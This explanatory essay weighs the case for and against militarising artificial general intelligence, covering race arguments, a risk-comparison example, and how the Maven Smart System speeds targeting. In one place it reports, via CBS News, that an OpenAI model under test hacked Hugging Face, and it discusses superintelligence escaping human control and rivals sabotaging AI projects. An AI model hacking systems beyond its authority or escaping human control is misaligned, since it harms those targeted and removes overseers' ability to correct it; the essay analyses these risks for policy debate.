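# Militarising artificial general intelligence for national survival: the case for and against

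## What does it mean to militarise artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A state would militarise it by developing it for war, or by taking a system that a company built for civilian customers and using it for military work such as picking targets, steering drones, breaking into networks and planning campaigns. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived. Most disagree, so for now the phrase refers to a plan. Armed forces already use narrower AI on a large scale, and public debate often fails to distinguish these existing weapons from AGI. Officials, defence companies and some AI researchers argue that a state that falls behind in either kind of AI risks its survival. Opponents argue that the race makes war, loss of control over AI and concentrated power more likely.

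### AGI, superintelligence and AI-enabled weapons

There is no agreed test for when AI becomes AGI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each used their own definition. The editors found much the same elements in most of them: the system does valuable tasks at or above the human level, across a general range, and with a degree of autonomy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar higher, at the level of the most competent humans. If two forecasters predict when "AGI" will arrive, the one using the higher bar will tend to name a later date.

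Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. In the usual account of how AGI would lead to ASI, AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers help to build better systems, which then do the research even better. The same loop may extend to designing and manufacturing chips. Researchers call a fast version of this an intelligence explosion. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

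An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system for targeting, command or cyber operations, that depends on AI for part of its function.

- **Targeting.** Software searches intelligence for likely targets and puts them in front of an operator. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System does this among other things; UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* describes it as an intelligence and targeting platform.
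- **Drones.** A program on board can keep a drone locked on to a vehicle for the last stretch of its flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link.
- **Cyber operations.** AI agents look for flaws in a network and exploit them, or find the flaws first and close them. In June 2026 an executive order told US agencies to give priority to the cyber defence of military information systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
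- **Command support.** Maven serves here too. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and the fusion of intelligence from many sources.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems, the first time they had a separate line. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that only $200 million of this was specifically for AI and automation. The whole line covered drones, ground vehicles, vessels and the software that supports them.

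Unlike any of these, a single AGI system could do every job on the list as well as civilian work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military uses of AI are already deeply integrated and often functionally identical. On that view, a government might militarise AGI without a visible weapons programme. It would need access to the model and a set of military tasks.

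### Two claims that people run together

The adoption claim is that a state undermines its security if it does not develop AI-enabled weapons. The race claim, which is much stronger, is that a state must reach AGI or ASI before its rivals to survive as an independent power.

The first claim is about degrees of advantage. An army whose targeting software is a year behind its neighbour's fights at a disadvantage, perhaps a serious one, but it can catch up by buying, copying or improvising. The race claim holds only if there is a threshold after which the state in second place never gets the chance to catch up. A state crosses that threshold when it gains a decisive military advantage, so large that it could defeat any rival, including nuclear powers, with acceptable losses.

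A defence minister in a country with nuclear weapons could consistently accept the adoption claim and decline to fund a crash AGI programme. She might order drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, pay for targeting software and hire AI specialists to protect her networks, because a hostile neighbour is doing the same and she expects to lose soldiers and territory otherwise. But if, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues, even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, then her country might lose money and influence by coming second to AGI, but not its independence. Conversely, someone who thinks ASI will settle everything could regard the drones as a waste of good engineers.

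Evidence for one claim may therefore not support the other. If AI-guided drones hit more targets than manually controlled ones, that supports the adoption claim but not the race claim. Official statements do not always make the distinction clear. A US defence official who spoke in August 2025 of taking "AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield", as MeriTalk reported, was talking about adoption. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was talking about the race when its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

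### Deterrence, dilemmas and control

Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an attacker that it would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from attacking. Between nuclear powers, this requires second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States secure it largely by hiding weapons in submarines and moving them on mobile launchers. An attacker then needs a nearly perfect success rate to prevent retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 100 hidden launchers and that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. Five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.9 per cent against each one. The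 independence assumption may fail, however, since a single breakthrough in detection might expose every launcher at once. That is one reason why the race claim depends so heavily on whether AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops whatever survives.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Even if neither side wants a war, each sees the other arming, cannot be sure why, and arms in turn. AI seems likely to worsen the problem, because intelligence services can count planes and missiles, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is hard to count, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government looking at a rival's new data centre may be unable to tell whether the models inside will be used to design medicines or plan air campaigns.

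A preventive attack is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, in which the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack can be rational, though grim, because a government that expects to be helpless in two years may prefer to fight today, even at poor odds. But the government is acting on its own belief about the future, which may be false. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that even if an AGI-enabled disarming strike is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could be enough to motivate an attack.

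Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike the other concepts in this group, it does not come from the study of earlier arms races, and it challenges their shared assumption that whoever builds the weapon gets to use it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that won the race might place itself at the head of the international order, but an ASI outside human control could take that place itself. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that in "a completely unfettered race" the probability of losing control within the next few decades is "way above 50%" (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). This is his own judgement, and other specialists would give very different figures, but the concern does not depend on his estimate. CBS News noted in the same report that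 an AI model OpenAI was testing had recently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and nobody regards that model as superintelligent.

### How near is AGI?

Measured progress has been very fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its present tasks unreliable beyond that length.

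A second measure is ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

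The third concerns the intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The figure deserves some caution because people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

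None of these measures AGI. Long computing tasks, puzzles and one company's internal research make up a small part of "most cognitive tasks", and a model may be very good at some of them and poor at closely related ones. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls AI capabilities "spiky". In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he describes OpenAI models that took a few hours to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, while AI systems can still fall short in common sense. Turner thinks scores on single tasks matter less than whether a system acquires the mix of persuasion, strategic thinking and cyber skills that would let it act on its own.

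Turner nevertheless expects superintelligence soon, perhaps within a year to 18 months. Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the military news site Defense One in November 2026, cites experts who also say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a wider range of one to ten years, according to CBS News. The group built its best-known scenario, published in April 2025, around 2027, but an update at the end of that year put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

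The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction), gives the most distant dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates the pace of progress. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave an even chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but it predates most of the progress described above.

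The two camps probably disagree by more than the twenty-odd years between their dates, because the people with the earliest dates are forecasting ASI, which is harder to reach than the institute's AGI. A government that takes both camps seriously cannot dismiss the possibility of AGI within this decade, but it has no good reason to treat it as certain.

### The label "super intelligence"

US government terminology is now a further source of confusion. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. Section 3 of the order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law, which is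 broad enough to include a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises the definition as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

The change was meant to improve AI's image. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times connects the order with public hostility to AI and mentions a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

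The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) summarises the department's position as a change of name, not mission. According to the department's announcement, which Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) follows closely, existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner", but Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, also said its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority". Under the order's definition, Stanley was referring to the AI the Pentagon already had, but a reader who takes "super intelligence" to mean ASI will think he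 was announcing that the United States has ASI and is arming itself with it.

The new name is easy to confuse with ASI. UA.News rendered it as "Superintelligence Office", using the single word that researchers use for ASI, although its article also explains that such systems do not exist. Vincent writes that the new term does not represent a technological milestone, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, cites experts who find it "more aspirational than accurate". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the Marine Corps said in October that the term covers the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use have not changed.

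The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. Unless Congress or the president adopts a different definition, the term means AI of any kind in federal documents.

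## Who calls for it, and how does their argument run?

Within six months in 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, the head of a leading AI company and a commission that advises Congress each called for a race to AGI. Most of the prominent calls since then have been for AI-enabled weapons instead. Their writers make only the adoption claim, although they often speak of a race too.

### The calls to race

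Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He expected AI systems to then take over AI research and thought they might reach ASI within about a year. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the racing argument, quotes his view that ASI would give "a decisive military advantage" and that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. He compared a lead of a year or two to the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted AI companies to guard their research as closely as military secrets, and the United States and its democratic allies to reach ASI before China, probably through a government project. He thought a healthy lead would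 also leave some time to make the system safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a milder case in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. In a passage on geopolitics, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build it quickly, keep advanced chips from adversaries and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. His plan requires the coalition to win a race to powerful AI, but he allowed that its lead might be temporary and did not say that a democracy in second place would lose its independence. As Katzke and Futerman point out,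 such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their own security. Amodei has since called for slower progress in two 2026 essays, both titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The call with the most official standing came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the commission in 2000, when it was about to normalise trade with China, to monitor both China and the executive branch, as the commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 annual report was the Manhattan Project-like programme for racing to AGI. The commission set a high bar for AGI, well on the way to ASI, by defining it as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

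MeriTalk reported that the recommendation had two practical parts. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders American suppliers must fill first. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would not let the government seize private property, but would give it first claim on every AI chip that Nvidia sold, on capacity in existing data centres, and on the electrical transformers that new ones need. Ball thought this came close to government command over any resource that the race required, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

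Two commissioners defended the idea in public. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to move first. He said the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

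### Did the commission argue for its proposal?

Ball's main complaint was that the report hardly argued for its recommendation. The report runs to almost 800 pages and has a detailed section on competition with China in AI, yet as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation. Its wording also did not match the rest of the text. He suspected that some of those responsible had inserted the passage to see how the public would react.

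He then listed questions that the commission could have addressed. One was whether large general-purpose models give a decisive military advantage, since many of the military uses in the report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably do not depend on them. Another was whether the atomic bomb is the right comparison. Every modern army needs electricity and computers, but nobody thinks of them as weapons, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been odd. Ball also asked who would run the project, whether the government would merge the leading companies, which company's technical approach would prevail, and whether the companies' many foreign employees could take part. He doubted that the United States would win a race run by government command, and quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months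 and concentrate its chips there if it chose to.

Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and wondered whether giant data centres would be worth their price. Measurements of progress since then give little support to that doubt, but his other questions don't depend on the forecast and remain good ones. A proposal can be right even if its sponsors fail to argue for it. But Ball's objection removes the authority that the recommendation seemed to have as the considered finding of a respected body, and leaves others to make the argument.

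The commission no longer seems to be calling for an AGI programme, at least in public. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) identifies ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important, and none of the nine that are public proposes such a programme. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does. The published recommendations on AI focus on denying chips to China. The Commerce Department would require tracking technology in advanced chips, and Chinese customers would have to rent access to the most powerful ones through the cloud, where the supplier can watch for military use and cut it off.

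The commissioners still made the race argument about quantum computing. They wanted a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, arguing that the first country to build a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that others rely on. They wrote that first-mover advantage here "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". They said they were presuming, for the purposes of the recommendation, that China was racing and probably hiding its most advanced work. In one respect this argument is better than the one for AGI the year before, because it rests on a specific thing the winner could do that the loser could not easily undo.

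The commission published its 2026 report on 18 November. The contents page of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes AI proposals that are again defensive. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need an independent security assessment before use in critical infrastructure or national security work. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity from American customers. The commission also reported that the Chinese armed forces are seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI, and that China remains well behind in available computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). A state with a lead in computing power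 can try to keep it by restricting its rival's supplies, without a crash programme of its own.

### The calls for AI-enabled weapons

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his senior colleague Nicholas Zamiska published *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and then turned its best engineers over to advertising, photo-sharing and food delivery. They think these engineers owe the country a debt and should help to defend it. They also want a new Manhattan Project for targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. Most of this is the adoption claim, but they also say that the United States and its allies should keep exclusive control of the most sophisticated AI for the battlefield. That goes further, because a state can only keep exclusive control if it stays ahead of everyone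 else indefinitely.

Palantir condensed the book into 22 points in April 2026 and posted them online. It argues that someone is going to build AI weapons, so the only open questions are who and for what purpose, and that America's adversaries will not stop to debate the matter. It also claims that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that an age of deterrence built on AI is about to begin. If that were true, nuclear weapons would no longer protect a state that fell behind in AI, and the adoption claim would start to turn into the race claim. But Palantir only asserts this in a sentence or two, and the case for drones or targeting software does not depend on it.

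In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separate the two claims more carefully than anyone else on the list. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the Pentagon. Under the heading of competitiveness, they write that a strong military increasingly depends on having such weapons and on bringing AI into its command systems with care. They class drone design as a "tame" problem, which engineers can solve by ordinary methods. They think it is harder to secure the supply chains, reorganise armed forces so that AI spreads through them, and keep meaningful human control over command systems that use it. They also want the United States to make its own high-end chips, because the present supply depends on Taiwan.

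*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the race that Aschenbrenner calls for. It agrees that ASI might give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, and compares a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But it warns that a race for dominance endangers every state, including the leader. It expects rivals to sabotage any serious bid for dominance, and calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). One can therefore accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about the power of ASI, favour AI-enabled weapons, and still advise against the race.

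In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wanted an "AI-first" force, ordered a set of fast-moving projects on drone swarms, AI agents for battle management and similar tasks, and told the department to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He described military AI as a race, by which he meant getting existing technology into service faster than an adversary does, so the memorandum makes the adoption claim. He also wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want. That may be a sensible rule for a tool that sorts supply requests. Applied to ASI, it would settle without argument the central question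 of the debate, which is whether delay is more dangerous than misalignment.

The most recent initiative began in September 2026, when President Trump proposed an "AI Force" that would "cherish" the technology and help it to grow while also "looking for BAD" (post quoted in Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, by then renamed the "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach at the launch of the "super intelligence" order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Promoting an industry and watching it for misuse is compatible with either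 claim but does not commit the government to one. The force's name, which follows the federal relabelling of AI, is not evidence that the United States has decided to race to ASI.

### Do the sellers' interests matter?

Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, sells what Karp and Zamiska recommend, so a government that took their advice would buy more of its software. Helberg was a senior adviser to Karp while he sat on the commission that proposed the AGI programme. Scale AI also stood to gain from that programme. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bets on the developments he had predicted.

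The reply is that an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. If drones with onboard AI hit more targets, that is true whether or not the person saying so owns shares in the manufacturer. Armies have always bought weapons from people who profited from the sale, and they badly needed some of those weapons. Excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude almost everybody who knows the technology well, including many who warn against it.

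This reply is correct but incomplete, because readers cannot check every premise themselves and must sometimes rely on the source. A company knows how its own targeting software has performed in combat, but outsiders mostly do not. Outsiders also mostly cannot check claims about what the next model will be able to do, or about a rival's secret programme. A commercial interest in such claims is a good reason to ask for independent tests before believing them, but not to assume they are false. The interest has much less bearing on the structure of the argument, which anyone can examine.

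### The argument in five premises

None of the advocates sets out the case step by step, but most of them rely on some version of the following:

1. AI brings large military gains.
2. Rivals will build it whatever we do.
3. Being behind is intolerable.
4. A lost lead cannot be recovered.
5. We can win the race and keep control of the result.

Proponents conclude that their country must reach AGI first. Whether this follows depends on how strongly one reads each of the two premises, and they need quite different readings.

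The adoption claim only requires that the military gains be large enough to matter in a war and that being behind harm a state, though not necessarily destroy it. It doesn't depend on predicting what rivals will do, since several of them already field such weapons. The race claim needs much stronger versions of these premises. The gains must amount to a decisive military advantage, and being behind must mean the end of a state's independence.

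Only the race claim depends on the premise that a lost lead cannot be recovered, because a state that adopts AI-enabled weapons late can still catch up. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would be irrecoverable only if the advance were sudden as well as large. If AI improved military power gradually, other states would keep pace with their own projects and would see the danger early enough to interfere. They therefore apply the argument to ASI and not to AGI, whose benefits might go to the country that spreads it best through its economy rather than the one that builds it first. This is a problem for the commission, because its programme was supposed to stop at AGI.

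The survival argument needs weaker premises for a small country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lesser kind of superiority, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure or with a new generation of drones. A nuclear power could survive an opponent with such weapons, but a small country without nuclear protection might not. Such a country has little prospect of winning a race to AGI, however, so the practical advice for it would still be to adopt what it can and look for allies.

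The last premise, that we can win and keep control, also separates the two claims. The adoption claim needs a modest version of it, since a drone must not attack its own side. But a commander who finds that a drone is unreliable can ground the fleet and go back to the old one. The race claim concerns a system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear power, and if people lost control of it, they would have nothing stronger to stop it with. The racing state must also win, which Ball, for one, did not take for granted.

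Political arguments rely most on the premise about rivals. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). Kuiken's remark about the direction in which everyone is headed and Palantir's 22 points appeal to the same idea. The key words in the premise are "whatever we do". China might want AGI so much that it would pursue it even if the United States stopped. It might also pursue AGI mainly because it sees the United States doing so, in which case an American crash programme would help create the threat used to justify it. Officials in Washington can't tell which is true because they see only that China is investing heavily.

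The argument has a further gap because, even if all five premises are true, something else might protect a state better than racing. The state could restrict a rival's supply of chips, threaten to sabotage the rival's project, or agree with the rival that neither will build ASI. To conclude that it should race, an advocate has to add the premise that none of these would work as well. Aschenbrenner and Amodei did at least discuss why they put little trust in cooperation with China at the time, but the commission did not supply this premise.

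Any other state can use the same reasoning. A Chinese official could adopt the same five premises with the names swapped and conclude that it would be intolerable for China to come second. Katzke and Futerman start their critique from this point. The racing argument assumes that states put survival first and understand what ASI would do to the balance of power. A rival like this has a strong reason to stop an American project before it is finished.

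### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

An advocate of racing can admit that the risk of losing control of ASI is serious and still argue that leaving ASI to a rival is riskier. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. The American government regards these two outcomes as equally bad.

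On these numbers, building ASI leads to disaster in 10 per cent of cases and refraining leads to disaster in 20 per cent. A government that cares above all about its own survival will therefore build it, even though it knows that this puts humanity at risk. The example shows that this can happen without anyone being reckless or stupid, so an answer to the case for racing has to compare the danger of ASI with the danger of holding back.

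War does not appear in the example, although it is the first danger that Katzke and Futerman discuss in the same paper. It is easy to put in. Let *w* be the chance that racing provokes a war before ASI is finished, and suppose that the war would be as bad as the other disasters. The racing state then comes through safely only if it avoids the war and afterwards keeps control, which has a probability of (1 − *w*) × 0.9. If it refrains, it comes through safely with a probability of 0.8. Racing is better as long as

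(1 − *w*) × 0.9 > 0.8, that is, *w* < 1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.11.

Racing is therefore the better choice only if the risk of war is below about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, racing ends in disaster in 14.5 per cent of cases and is still safer than refraining. At 15 per cent, the figure rises to 23.5 per cent, and the government should hold back. The threshold is a little above the 10-point difference between the two original risks because a war that stops the project also removes the chance of losing control of its product.

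The threshold depends heavily on the other two numbers. It equals (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of losing control if the United States builds ASI and *q* is the chance that China builds it if the United States refrains.

| Loss of control if the US builds ASI (*p*) | China builds ASI if the US refrains (*q*) | Risk of war above which refraining is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 16% |
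| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 15% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 10% | 80% | 78% |

A government convinced that China will go ahead regardless will be near the bottom of the table, where restraint is the better choice only if the risk of war is enormous. One that thinks China would probably stop if the United States did will be near the top. So people who agree about the dangers of ASI can give opposite advice if they disagree about China.

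The example makes several other assumptions, some of which favour racing. The most important is that a Chinese ASI would be as bad as losing control of an American one. Katzke and Futerman assume this because they are modelling a state that considers subjection to an adversary no better than extinction. Many people would disagree with that ranking. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom they quote, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind by igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic test. If being at China's mercy is only half as bad as extinction, and China would keep control of its ASI, then the 20 per cent risk is only as bad as a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and the case for racing fails even without counting the risk of war.

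The example also puts the United States on the verge of success. In a real race it might spend years and vast sums, raise the risk of war throughout, and then come second. The example also treats the 20 per cent as fixed, so nothing the United States does can change China's plans. If an agreement with inspections cut that figure to 8 per cent, restraint would be the safer choice even with no risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think this is closer to the real situation, which they describe as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same.

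Other assumptions in the extended version favour restraint. It treats any war as a total disaster, although a rival might attack only data centres, perhaps with cyberattacks, and the fighting might end there. If the war were half as bad as losing control, and still ended the American project, the threshold would rise from 11 to 25 per cent. The extended version also sets the risk of war at zero if the United States refrains from racing. But if China raced alone, it might also provoke an attack, possibly by the United States, so *w* should stand for the additional risk from an American race.

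Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and 11 per cent is not an estimate. The arithmetic does show that the case for racing requires comparing at least three risks, and that an advocate who mentions only the danger of a Chinese ASI has left out two of them. Advocates of the adoption claim do not need to make the same comparison, since a country that buys AI-guided drones is not risking human survival, but they do have to show that the weapons work.

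## What have AI-enabled weapons changed in war so far?

AI has made target selection faster and helped drones hit targets despite jamming, and it can now break into test networks without human help. Its effect on the outcome of any war is much harder to judge, because most published figures come from armies, officials or manufacturers, and nobody can observe how the same campaign would have gone without AI.

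### How the Maven Smart System finds a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Analysts couldn't keep up with satellite images either. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the project, takes an operator from raw data to a strike in roughly four steps.

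1. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst should then confirm or reject the label.
3. The operator selects a target, and a program ranks the weapons that could hit it by such things as time, distance and fuel.
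4. The request goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the operator sends the order from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

Language models let users question the system in ordinary English and search thousands of detections for patterns. Anthropic's Claude was doing this when the war with Iran began, although the company and the Pentagon were already disputing limits on the model's use.

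Much of the time saved has little to do with AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said operators had moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Connecting those systems would have saved a lot of work even without a computer-vision model.

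The best-known figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one of the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. She left out operational details because the system was in use, so outsiders cannot tell what was being compared. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, which is much easier than combat.

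Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven and has since retired, gives a smaller figure for the saving in staff, 90 per cent instead of 99. He said on a podcast that the system had let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's summary of a report in The Economist. The two figures may describe different tasks.

### What Maven did in the war with Iran

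US forces used Claude through a Palantir system in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but almost nothing is public about what it contributed. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February is a much larger test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

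These counts of targets struck don't show how many were worth striking, or how many the same forces could have struck with older software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). There is also reason to doubt that AI accounts for most of the first day's strikes. CENTCOM keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Hitting 1,000 places in a day also requires enough missiles, aircraft and crews.

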